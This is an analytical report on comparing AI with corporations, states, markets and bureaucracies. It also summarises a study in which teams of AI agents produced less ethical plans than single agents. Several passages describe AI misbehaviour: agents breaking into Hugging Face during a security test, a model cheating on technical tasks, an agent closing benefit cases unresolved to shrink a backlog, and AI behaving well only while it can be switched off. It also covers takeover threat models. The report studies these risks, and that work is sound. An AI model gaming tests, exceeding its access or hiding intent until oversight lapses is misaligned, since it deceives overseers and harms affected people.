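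Stross compared companies with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but can't change its goal, so it eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, whatever this does to the people who built it. He argued that every company similarly pursues revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. Companies usually raise revenue by selling what they claim to sell, but sometimes they do it by changing the world around them. Carmakers, for example, paid lobbyists to obtain laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Stross counted the roughly 1.25 million road deaths each year as a side effect of selling cars, though he credited government regulation with making cars much safer.

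In *Emergences*, the computer scientist Danny Hillis (2019) counts nation states as well as corporations among these early intelligences. He thinks they have acquired goals that don't quite match those of their founders, owners, employees or customers, and that none of these people can control them. His reason is the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he states as the rule that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls.

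Ashby's own version of the law assumes that no response leads to the same result for two kinds of trouble. Under that assumption, a manager who faces 12 kinds of trouble and has three possible responses is left with at least 12 / 3 = 4 possible results, so she can't guarantee the one she wants. But some responses lead to the same result whatever the trouble. A court that dissolves a company, for example, ends all its plans at once without having to understand any of them. Ashby's law is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can steer everything a large company does, but not to doubt that someone can stop it.

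Stross and Hillis expect different things from AI. In 2017 Stross saw little sign that anyone would soon build a human-like, self-directed AI system. But he expected that laws, already too slow to keep up with companies, would be even less use against fast-changing software. He said the European Union's rule on cookie notices would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s, but it arrived in 2011. Uber had been spreading for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

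Hillis expects machines that outthink us. In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), he observed that organisations serve people imperfectly, but that we could not feed seven billion people without them. He predicted that thinking machines would be like that, "only more so". In 2019 he proposed that people first learn to control corporations, which should be easier than controlling an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

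### Is the fear of AI really a fear of companies?

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang, uses the comparison to cast doubt on the danger of advanced AI. Chiang starts with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI system that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. He argues that technology companies are the ones that really behave like this. They try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, and they ignore the damage. In his view, billionaires expect AI to be ruthless because they built their own businesses ruthlessly.

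Stross, more mildly, called Musk's alarm "curiously mirror blind", meaning that Musk had not noticed how well the description fitted his own companies. Chiang accepted that the fears were sincere but denied that they reflected a real threat. He was far more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He later said in an interview that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it (quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*).

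The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance between two things can't show that one of them is unreal. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that engineers will never build one. He was also wary of explaining a fear by the character of the person who has it. Therapists sometimes decide that a patient who says her husband hates their children is describing her own feelings, then learn that he has been abusing the children. Alexander traced the worry about AI to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, not to billionaires.

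Alexander is right that if companies do pursue a narrow goal at everyone else's expense, it is a little more believable that an AI system could do so too. Some of his readers replied that the essay was really about capitalism, so a defence of AI risk misses Chiang's point. That is a fair reading of most of the essay, but Chiang also gives a reason for doubting the AI scenarios.

His reason concerns what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Most adults can do this, so he found it odd that an AI system clever enough to defeat humanity could not. Then he realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them presumably have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

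This comparison undermines his reassurance. A company can be very capable and employ many thoughtful people, yet still not change course. As Slate Star Codex puts it, Facebook in a sense "knows" that people enjoy spending time together offline, because it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. An AI system might likewise understand what people want and have no reason to provide it.

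Arbital uses the word "derailing" for saying that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very improbable. The charge is fair when someone offers the behaviour of companies as an answer to a question about AI. But there is a good reason to discuss the two together. As one of Alexander's readers pointed out, companies that mainly want money are the most likely builders of powerful AI. If a company cuts short its safety tests to release a model before a competitor does, its behaviour is one of the causes of the danger, whether or not corporations are a good analogy for AI.

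### Grace's test

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations more carefully. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. She sets out the basic argument for expecting such a catastrophe from AI and then repeats it with corporations in place of AI systems. In outline, it runs as follows:

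| Step | Superhuman AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They will have goals | Goal-directed systems are useful, so people will build them | Goal-directed companies are useful, so people found them |
| The goals will be bad | Nobody knows how to specify human values, and most other goals give a system reasons to seize control of everything | Nobody has written human values into a company's articles either, and more control would help it raise revenue |
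| They will be able to get their way | Greater intelligence lets them take control, either suddenly or by slowly gathering power | Companies can do things no individual can, and they gather money and influence |
| Conclusion | The future will probably be very bad | The future will probably be very bad |

Grace says that corporations cause real problems, but we don't usually think of those problems as existentially deadly. Since hardly anyone accepts the argument's conclusion about corporations, it must leave something out. Perhaps companies are fairly safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be that dangerous. If so, anyone making the argument about AI has to add and defend the premise that AI will be different in that respect.

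Grace still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she can't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Her test is useful because it turns a vague comparison into a search for the missing premise, and there are several candidates.

### Would the staff refuse?

Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a company is made up of people who might balk at turning humans into paperclips. Arbital points out that this is true even of tobacco companies. Companies also rarely act as one against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders. Managers turn down profitable crimes because they might go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would take most of the risk and get only part of the benefit.

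Employees' conscience and self-interest protect people inside a company much better than people outside it. Tobacco companies went on promoting cigarettes for decades after their own scientists had linked smoking to cancer, and thousands of Wells Fargo employees cheated customers when their pay or jobs depended on it. Conscience and self-interest explain quite well why no company has tried to kill everyone, but they are a weak reason to expect companies to avoid harming outsiders.

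The protection also depends on how many people a plan needs. Suppose it needs 1,000, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. It then goes ahead with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten people, it goes ahead 90% of the time. (Real employees aren't independent, because the same bonuses and fears influence all of them, so large plans succeed more often than this.)

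Hillis thinks companies are already losing this protection. Employees used to be able to ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but companies now build more of their policies into software, so employees can't help even if they want to. A company that replaced nearly all its staff with AI systems would have to rely on those systems to refuse such policies. The record of past corporations would be a poor guide even to that company's behaviour, because people did the work in all of them.

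### Rivals of equal strength

According to Arbital, companies also face opponents that think as fast as they do and at least as well: other corporations, alliances of corporations, governments, the public and trading partners. Few companies stay dominant for long. Stross says that a typical company in the S&P 500 share index had a lifespan of 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017, largely because companies buy one another.

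An AI system might have rivals too, including other AI systems. Arbital argues that one system could escape this competition, mainly because of speed. In its example, the leading project's system becomes able to improve itself two months before the next project's does. If that system thinks 100 times as fast as a person, it gets the equivalent of nearly 17 years of thought in those two months. If many companies' systems improve gradually and at similar rates, no system gets such a lead.

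Grace doubts that being cleverer than any one person would be enough to win. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. A somewhat superhuman system could speed up a project like that, but it couldn't replace the whole workforce. It might also have no property, no vote and no wages, and people might distrust it.

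Grace adds that taking over the world would be a very hard way to achieve most goals. She imagines AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share while more or less obeying the law. People might end up buying far too much from Amazon, but murdering everyone would never look like the best strategy. This is plausible as long as a takeover stays hard, but it gets easier as a system becomes stronger compared with everyone else, so her point applies more to the first superhuman systems than to later ones.

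### Companies that pull in several directions

Companies might be fairly harmless because they are incoherent. In this debate, an agent is coherent if all its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples isn't coherent. She would pay a little for each swap and end up with her original fruit and less money. A coherent agent doesn't waste resources like this, and it takes any worthwhile opportunity to get more of what it wants.

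Arbital notes that neither companies nor the people in them meet this standard. Companies sometimes fight hard to survive, but sometimes their executives are too lazy to respond to a competitor. Stross also conceded that real companies differ from the paperclip maximiser, because they pursue several goals at once: their official business, profit, new markets and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

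The incoherence of companies distinguishes them from AI only if AI systems are more coherent, and Grace gives reasons to doubt that they must be. She describes a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Customers might prefer such a robot, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw.

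That may well be true of housework, but people will also want AI to do things that nobody has managed, such as preventing every disease, and reflexes made for familiar situations won't be enough for that. A system that succeeds has to find new methods, some of which could involve deceiving people or taking resources it should leave alone. It doesn't have to be perfectly coherent to find them. So incoherence may be part of why companies are less dangerous than a paperclip maximiser, but it is a weak basis for predicting how companies and AI will differ.

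### Growing without hiring

A company has to hire people to grow, and it can't make them think faster. Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has about 2.1 million workers, or roughly one in 3,900 people alive, so it would be vastly outnumbered in a struggle against the rest of humanity. If a developer ran two million copies of a human-level AI system at 100 times human speed, the copies could do as much thinking as 200 million people, and the developer could double that by buying more computers.

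Arbital adds that the copies could cooperate perfectly, and that one enlarged system could solve problems that can't be divided among separate minds, the kind on which groups of people gain least. A superintelligence might also come up with tactics no human has imagined, and it might eventually no longer need to bargain with anyone. A company has to keep its suppliers and customers willing to deal with it, but a system that could build whatever it needed would not have that reason for restraint.

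Grace agrees that quantity matters. If all AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. She objects that the basic argument doesn't establish how much thinking AI systems will do, how soon they will do it, or how much of it will serve their own goals.

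AI's ability to grow more capable is the most convincing difference between it and companies, and it answers part of Grace's objection. She defines superhuman AI as only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a large company is a reasonable comparison for such a system. But developers have strong reasons to go further. If one side in an election or a price war has a powerful AI system, the other will want a better one. Someone who expects AI to keep improving can consistently say that a company would be just as dangerous if it could outthink the rest of humanity, but that no company can.

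Arbital also rejects the inference that superintelligence will be no more dangerous than corporations, labelling it "precedented therefore harmless". This is a sound objection to treating the record of companies as general reassurance about AI. But it doesn't restore the original argument for catastrophe, which now depends on a forecast of how far and how fast AI will improve, and companies provide no evidence about that.

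### A company with an army

History also gives some reason to doubt Grace's claim that people can keep corporations under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". When Hillis said that corporations couldn't get very big before modern information technology, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked about the East India Company. Hillis replied that it had been less tightly coordinated. Brooks later said that the company had its own information technology, because schools taught its clerks uniform writing and arithmetic so that any clerk could replace another.

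London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal empire, which ruled most of India. The Company lost, paid a fine, asked for pardon and went back to trading. By the 1750s the empire was falling apart, and the Company and its French rival had both built up armies of Indian soldiers to fight each other. In 1757 the Company defeated the ruler of Bengal with the help of one of his own commanders. In 1765 the emperor gave it the right to collect taxes from tens of millions of people in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers.

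The supposed safeguards did not prevent any of this. The Company needed people to fight for it and collect its taxes, and enough were willing. It had strong rivals, but competition with the French was one of the reasons it raised an army. It was very incoherent, since a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, and many of its employees made private fortunes while the Company came close to bankruptcy in 1772. The people running it also thought no faster than its enemies did.

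A famine struck Bengal in 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who became the East India Company's governor there in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though many historians think this is too high. He also reported that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768.

The East India Company wanted profit as much in 1686 as in 1757, but by 1757 its opponents were much weaker. Its decades of peaceful trading were a poor guide to what it would do once conquest became feasible. Similarly, an AI system's good behavior while people can switch it off could be a poor guide to what it would do once they can't.

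The comparison is imperfect because the British navy and army helped the Company make its conquests, and because the Company needed living people to pay taxes and weave cloth, which an AI system able to do all its own work would not. Britain also eventually brought the Company under control. Parliament tightened its supervision in 1773, created a government board to oversee it in 1784, and ended its rule in 1858 after a huge rebellion. But Company rule ended a century after the conquest of Bengal, and the people of Bengal then came under the rule of the British government. Grace's claim is therefore true of the Company only if "people" means the British state rather than the Company's subjects.

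### Are governments a better comparison?

If the most powerful AI systems are the ones to worry about, it makes sense to compare them with the most powerful organisations, which are governments. The United States government spends about ten times as much a year as the largest company takes in, and it has thousands of nuclear weapons. *The Handover* (2023), by the political scientist David Runciman, treats corporations, states and AI as a single subject.

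Governments have done worse things than companies have. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether to believe it, and he correctly reported a false alarm.

Still, no government has ever ruled the whole world, and none has caused human extinction. This record is reassuring only to the extent that it would be unlikely if the danger were real. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since then would have been 0.99^77, or about 46%, so the absence of a nuclear war is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size. It is much stronger evidence against a risk of 10%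 a year, because the chance of avoiding war for that long would then have been about 1 in 3,300.

Modern companies also seem tame partly because governments restrain them. Governments don't let companies own nuclear weapons, and they can fine a company, break it up or jail its directors. Most of the reassuring evidence about corporations comes from companies that were subject to a stronger organisation. It supports some optimism about AI systems if people can still overrule them, but very little otherwise.

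The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Hillis that people had on average become healthier and safer since corporations and nation states appeared, and that he therefore had no reason to assume such agents must frustrate human goals. Hillis answered that it was "a matter of power balance". People still influence corporations, he said, but technology may be tipping the balance because it has helped very large companies coordinate and gather resources more than it has helped individuals influence them.

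## Is AI better compared with markets and bureaucracies than with a mind?

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that AI, bureaucracies and markets are all inventions for processing more information than a single human mind can take in. He thinks the usual comparison of AI with a human mind leaves out too much, since societies have long entrusted important decisions to systems that are neither people nor computers.

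Danzig finds two features common to markets, bureaucracies and machines. Each accepts only a narrow kind of input. A market takes bids and offers, a bureaucracy takes entries on forms, and an image-recognition program takes pixels. Each then finds patterns in its inputs without working out what causes them. Danzig compares this to Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses, which Kepler made without knowing why they do. Isaac Newton explained it about two-thirds of a century later. In his account, the limit applies to junior officials within a bureaucracy, while senior officials can think about causes.

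Several familiar complaints follow from this. The systems are opaque because each result comes from many small inputs, and no single one explains it. They are brittle because they rely on past patterns, which can break down when conditions change. They miss context because they can't take in anything that doesn't fit their format. For example, a form that asks for a home address has no box for someone who sleeps on a different friend's sofa every night.

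Danzig wrote in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that insight into causes was still exclusively human. That claim is now hard to defend. A current language model can explain why pushing down a barometer's needle won't bring rain, and it can trace a fault through a program it has never seen. People still disagree about whether the model understands its explanations, but a market can't produce any. So "patterns without causes" describes markets much better than it describes present AI.

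### Seducing, commanding and scavenging

Danzig also distinguishes the systems by how they get their data. Markets give people an incentive to reveal information. A trader who hears of a frost in Florida can profit by buying orange juice early, and her purchase reveals some of what she knows. Bureaucracies require people to provide information, as when a tax office orders them to report their income. For most of the field's history, AI developers could do neither, so they either collected data that others had produced or generated it through simulation. Simulation works well for Go, which has fixed rules, but nobody can write down the rules by which customers or voters behave.

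Danzig concludes from this that even a superintelligence would know nothing without data. It would need to know where its targets were to use weapons, and a lot about people to manipulate them. Anyone who controls the data therefore has some control over the machine. Officials often withhold data for reasons of their own, and Danzig cites an American commission's finding that the Defense Department scattered the data needed for machine learning across separate systems or threw it away.

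This protection is getting weaker. Danzig expected phones, cameras and sensors to make AI less dependent on markets and bureaucracies. People now also describe their illnesses and business plans to chatbots in return for advice, and AI systems that can search the web can look for information they lack.

### Who needs to understand the system?

Danzig doesn't think opacity is always a problem. Hardly anyone can explain how a share price came about, and he argues that if markets were predictable we wouldn't need them. How much opacity matters depends on a person's relation to the system, and he distinguishes four such relations. A bank that uses AI to assess loans could involve all of them:

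- **Subjects** are the people whom the system assesses, such as loan applicants. Danzig thinks they mind less about failing to understand the system than about its failure to understand them.
- **Users** employ the system for their own purposes, like a customer who asks the bank's app to work out her repayments. She needs to understand it no better than a driver understands an automatic gearbox.
- **Partners** combine the system's output with things it can't take into account. A loan officer who can overrule the system has to know when it is reliable, so he needs training and some explanation of its results.
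- **Overseers**, such as bank regulators, look for hidden faults. Their job requires distrust, and opacity gets in their way the most.

The general demand that AI should be "explainable" needs correcting, because an explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another. A loan customer may only want to know that her repayments are right, while a regulator wants to know whether the system turns down applicants from one district more often than equally reliable applicants from another.

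But opacity probably matters more to the people being judged than Danzig allows. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, describe how American lenders routinely judged people by broad categories such as sex, race or neighbourhood until the 1970s. "Redlining", refusing loans in mostly Black districts, was plain to anyone who looked at a map, so people could organise against it. Lenders then began scoring individuals, and machine learning added much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Such a score discards less information than the old categories did, but it is harder to fight because people whose phones are often low on battery don't know that they form a group.

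### Will AI stop seeming artificial?

People once found markets and bureaucracies unnatural too. Danzig quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner's description of the market system as "born in agony" between the thirteenth century and the nineteenth, as land and labour became things to buy and sell. People still criticise both systems, but seldom for being artificial. Danzig predicts that the same unease about AI will fade as people get used to it, though he expects a worse period first, because AI is spreading faster than the older systems did.

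Danzig is probably right about the unease. But his evidence comes from markets and bureaucracies, which lasted, and people never had time to get used to inventions that failed, such as hydrogen-filled passenger airships. People can also get used to something harmful, as drivers did with leaded petrol. Danzig doesn't claim otherwise. He expects disputes over the values built into AI to grow, as they did with markets, and he thinks the most urgent concerns are about how companies and governments will use it.

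### Models as summaries of what people have written

Danzig widens the word "intelligence" to include markets. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) do nearly the opposite, arguing that large models are not intelligent agents. A cultural technology, such as writing or a library, lets people use what others have learned. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, organises information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. They argue that large models do both. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from.

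Danzig thanks Henry Farrell for sharing his ideas about markets and bureaucracies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their positions independently.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) develop the position further in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They argue that a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, much as a price is a coarse-graining of supply and demand. Every coarse-graining loses detail, and the loss can be harmful. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues point out that before 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and gave little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

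Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains how a language model loses information. Training fits a probability model to sequences of words, and a prompt selects the part of the model that describes what tends to follow such words. Most prompts are new, so the model has to treat them as similar to text it was trained on. This "smoothing" lets it answer new questions sensibly but also erases some differences.

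The effect also appears in a much simpler program, such as one that predicts how many days an insurance claim will take. Suppose that among 100 claims the program can't distinguish, 99 take 10 days and one takes 30. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 10.2 days, which is only 0.2 days off for 99 of the claims but 19.8 days off for the other. A more detailed program might learn to recognise the unusual claim, but it would then make the same kind of error on some still rarer claim.

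### One farm, three summaries

Imagine that hail destroys 40% of the wheat on Ana's farm, which normally yields 400 tonnes. On the surviving plants she notices blue-grey spots that she has never seen before. She is also thinking of giving up the farm to look after her father.

The market receives 160 tonnes less wheat. The world grows about 800 million tonnes a year, so this has no visible effect on the price. If the storm had ruined a whole region's crop, the price would have risen and distant bakers would have economised without hearing about the hail, but they couldn't have learned about spots or Ana's father from the price.

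Ana next fills in an insurance form with fields for the area, the usual yield, this year's yield and the main cause of the loss. She ticks "hail". The insurer can now treat her claim like thousands of others, but it learns nothing about the spots, because the form has room for only one cause.

Finally she writes to the agriculture ministry, which receives 10,000 letters and uses a language model to summarise them on one page. According to the summary, most farmers lost crops to hail, want faster payments and worry about debt. The minister could not have learned that from the price or the form. Only three letters mention blue-grey spots. Those letters are the most important if the spots are a new disease, but the model may leave them out or attribute the spots to rust, a common wheat disease.

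| | What it keeps | What it discards | Can anyone recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | How scarce wheat is compared with what buyers will pay | Who lost wheat, and why | Not from the price |
| Insurance form | Area, yields and one cause | Anything without a box | Rarely, but the blank form shows what is missing |
| Model's summary | The most common themes | Rare or unfamiliar details | Yes, if the ministry keeps the letters and someone thinks to ask |

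Farrell and Shalizi expect this kind of failure. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that AI is good at finding broad patterns in public comments but poor at finding what is both specific and new, which is often the reason for asking the public. They add that an official who meets an odd case can rethink what a rule means, while a program may apply the boundary it has learned with great confidence.

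The last row of the table is more favorable to AI than they are. The ministry could ask the model to list every symptom that fewer than ten farmers mention, and the model might well do this better than a tired clerk with 10,000 letters. All statistical models do worse on rare cases than on common ones, but to find out whether they do worse than the people they replace, somebody would have to compare the two on rare cases.

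Coarse-grainings can also move money from one group to another. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's account of the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade. Buyers sorted grain into a few broad grades so that traders no longer had to inspect every load. If the top grade allowed up to 2% dirt, a warehouse owner could buy a tonne with no dirt at the top price and a tonne with 4% dirt at a lower price, mix them, and sell two tonnes with 2% dirt at the top price. The first farmer was paid nothing extra for supplying grain much cleaner than the grade required, and the warehouse owner collected the value of the difference. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking system was robbing them. Farrell and Shalizi think people may have the same trouble with AI, whose internal categories often match no human concept.

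### AI agents are not much like card catalogues

Shalizi writes that fearing uncontrollable language models makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. This comparison looks much weaker in 2026, now that companies sell AI agents that pursue a task for hours using tools such as a web browser, and some of these agents act against instructions. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a security test had broken into the company Hugging Face. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, calls the arrival of such systems "the agentic turn" and says it complicates critical thinking about language models.

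Shalizi denies that language models have even the kind of goal a thermostat has. He argues that telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. This may be right about a model that only writes. But an AI agent that has to make a faulty program pass its tests runs the tests, reads the error messages and changes the code, and if one approach fails it tries another. That makes it goal-directed in the sense used from the beginning of this report, and much more clearly so than a thermostat.

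One reply from defenders of the social-technology view is that people see agents everywhere. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Farrell, 2025) describes the anthropologist Scott Atran's theory that belief in gods arises partly because people detect agents so readily that they find them in clouds and in the wind. A chatbot's friendly tone is therefore poor evidence of a mind. But researchers can test for goal-directed behaviour without relying on impressions, by blocking a system's usual route to an outcome and checking whether it finds another.

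Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offer a subtler account, which Farrell also describes, in which a language model plays roles. A person playing Twenty Questions picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a model need not pick one at the start. Each answer it gives rules out some objects, and it settles on one only at the end. In the same way, it can take on any of the characters in its training text, including the rogue AI of science fiction, without having an agenda of its own.

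This is a good reason not to infer a hidden personality from a few alarming remarks. It is less comforting once the model has tools, because an agent that is only playing a rogue AI can still delete a company's files. According to Farrell, Shanahan himself expects the line between playing a role and having one's own purposes to blur as such systems act more in the world.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that language models are not optimisers, although an optimiser adjusts them in training. They cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues suggesting that models become more of a "hot mess" the longer they reason. If so, long tasks may fail more often because a model acts incoherently than because it consistently pursues a bad goal. That would change which accidents to expect, but a disorganised system can still do serious harm, as the East India Company did.

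The last reply is that the view doesn't rule out artificial agents. In 2025, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle become an agent, but denied that making models larger and training them on more data would be enough. Developers have since also rewarded models for completing tasks and connected them to tools, so the new agents make that claim less relevant without refuting it. They also make Shalizi's description incomplete, because a model rewarded for passing tests is no longer just reproducing the patterns of its training text. Shalizi himself notes that training on human ratings already aims at something other than reproducing those patterns.

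A system can also be both a social technology and an agent, so the two kinds of comparison don't exclude each other. A corporation turns thousands of people's knowledge into budgets and reports, and it also pursues profit by many routes. Similarly, even if a language model summarises human culture, an AI agent built on it may still have goals. A market or a bureaucracy is a good comparison for a model that summarises letters, but a company is probably a better one for an agent that works on a task all day, because a company also combines other people's knowledge with its own aims.

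### Do the two views predict different things?

Farrell and Shalizi say that they are neither testing theories of superhuman AI nor predicting the future. But the view that models play roles and the view that training gives them lasting goals imply different patterns of misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves because its instructions resemble a science-fiction plot, rewording them should mostly stop it. If training has given it a general tendency to seek high scores, it should misbehave under many wordings and find a new method when developers block the old one. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol fit the second pattern somewhat better, because the model cheated in different ways on ordinary technical tasks. They don't rule out role-play, since people also cheat on tests and models have read about it, so the model could have been imitating them.

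The two views also differ over what AI would do to government. Some enthusiasts expect very capable AI to carry out a leader's orders without the distortion that comes from passing them through layers of officials. Farrell and Shalizi answer that officials do more than carry out orders. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation could determine how much of one was worth how much of the other. Farrell and Shalizi also expect junior officials to learn to write documents that make them look good to the models their superiors rely on. Their "hesitant bet" is that AI will make bureaucracies less controllable than AI's critics fear and its supporters hope.

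The point about conflicting aims holds whether or not AI systems are agents, because even a brilliant and obedient agent would need someone to choose between stimulus and relief. It is a weaker response to the fear that an AI system might make that choice itself.

The two views mostly draw attention to different harms. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues worry that large models will make culture more uniform, that their owners will profit at the expense of the people who wrote the training text, and that office workers will lose their jobs. They look to institutions that limited the harm from earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks. People who think of AI as an agent worry more about deception and loss of control, and want ways to monitor systems and shut them down. Farrell writes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that social upheavals look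 like "irrelevant froth" to people who expect superhuman AI within a few years.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues claim that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from real problems. This is possible, because politicians' time is limited, but the researchers don't measure the effect. The same system can also cause harm both by sorting people into categories, as a bureaucracy does, and by pursuing a goal, as an agent does. Suppose a benefits office tells an AI agent to clear its backlog. The agent might reject a grandmother who is raising two children, because her household resembles none of the common types. It might also close difficult cases without deciding them, because closed cases reduce the backlog. The office would have to check unusual claims separately to find rejections like the grandmother's, and ask claimants whether they received a decision to find the abandoned cases.

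## What happens when AI agents are organised into teams and firms?

Researchers can give an AI model a job to do alone, give the same job to a team of agents that all run on that model, and compare the results. If the team behaves worse, the reason can't be that it recruited worse members. Nobody can run a similar experiment on Wells Fargo, with one employee doing all the work, to find out how much of the cheating there came from the organisation and how much from the people in it.

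In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AI organisations with individual agents on 12 tasks. They define an AI organisation as several agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly studied its Claude models.

### A consultancy and a software team

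In ten of the tasks, a client asked an AI consultancy for a plan, for example to raise a bank's profits from lending, sell more painkillers or shrink a workforce. Each task drew on a real case in which a US federal agency had accused a company or person of breaking the law, such as Wells Fargo's false accounts or Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The agents played managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and a "communication director" wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to imagine a discussion among them before writing, so that role-playing alone would not explain any difference between it and the consultancy.

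Seven AI models from different developers graded each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The business criteria came from consulting competitions, and proposals scored higher if they were specific, inventive and likely to make money quickly. The ethics criteria came from the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and covered matters such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy. The ethics score measures how well a proposal fits Anthropic's specification for Claude, and Shen and colleagues don't claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

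The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager divided the work among coding agents, who had to get a colleague's approval for their code. The first task was to write a program that picks 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, using data in which misinformation tended to get more views. The second was to write one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the finished programs on new data and measured views and false articles for the first task, and costs and missed cases of sepsis for the second, so they didn't need AI graders.

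### Better for the client, worse by the specification

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent, on average, in the consultancy and both software tasks. In the consultancy, their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale.

Some of that gap arises because the single agent refused more often, and a refusal scores nearly full marks for ethics but does nothing for the client. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, 2.27 of the 2.92 points remained. Plans for expanding a social media company, for example, averaged 6.53 when a single agent wrote them and 3.41 when an organisation did.

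AI graders might also have been rewarding cautious language. To check this, the researchers asked paid volunteers to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing what kind of system had written them. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out each plan, regardless of how politely it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. However, only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed.

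### How the objections got lost

The agents' messages point to two causes, the first of which is the division of labour. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, mostly did their part without considering the whole plan. A single agent has to consider the whole request, and in these tests it always reasoned explicitly about ethics. Herbert Simon saw something similar to the narrow agents' behaviour among the officials responsible for Milwaukee's playgrounds, who each mistook their department's sub-goal for the playgrounds' purpose.

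The second cause is that objecting achieved little. Some agents emailed their concerns to colleagues, who ignored the concerns and left the objectors out of later emails. Agents that refused to take part also stopped receiving messages. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mainly from agents that had gone along with the plan.

In the lending task, the bank had noticed that its most profitable borrowers were often poor or from minorities, because they extended their loans and paid late fees. In the example Shen and colleagues print, the single agent refused to target these people and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. The organisation proposed finding such borrowers through postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. It scored 5.5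 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, but the only result was advice to document the business reasons for the scheme in case regulators asked.

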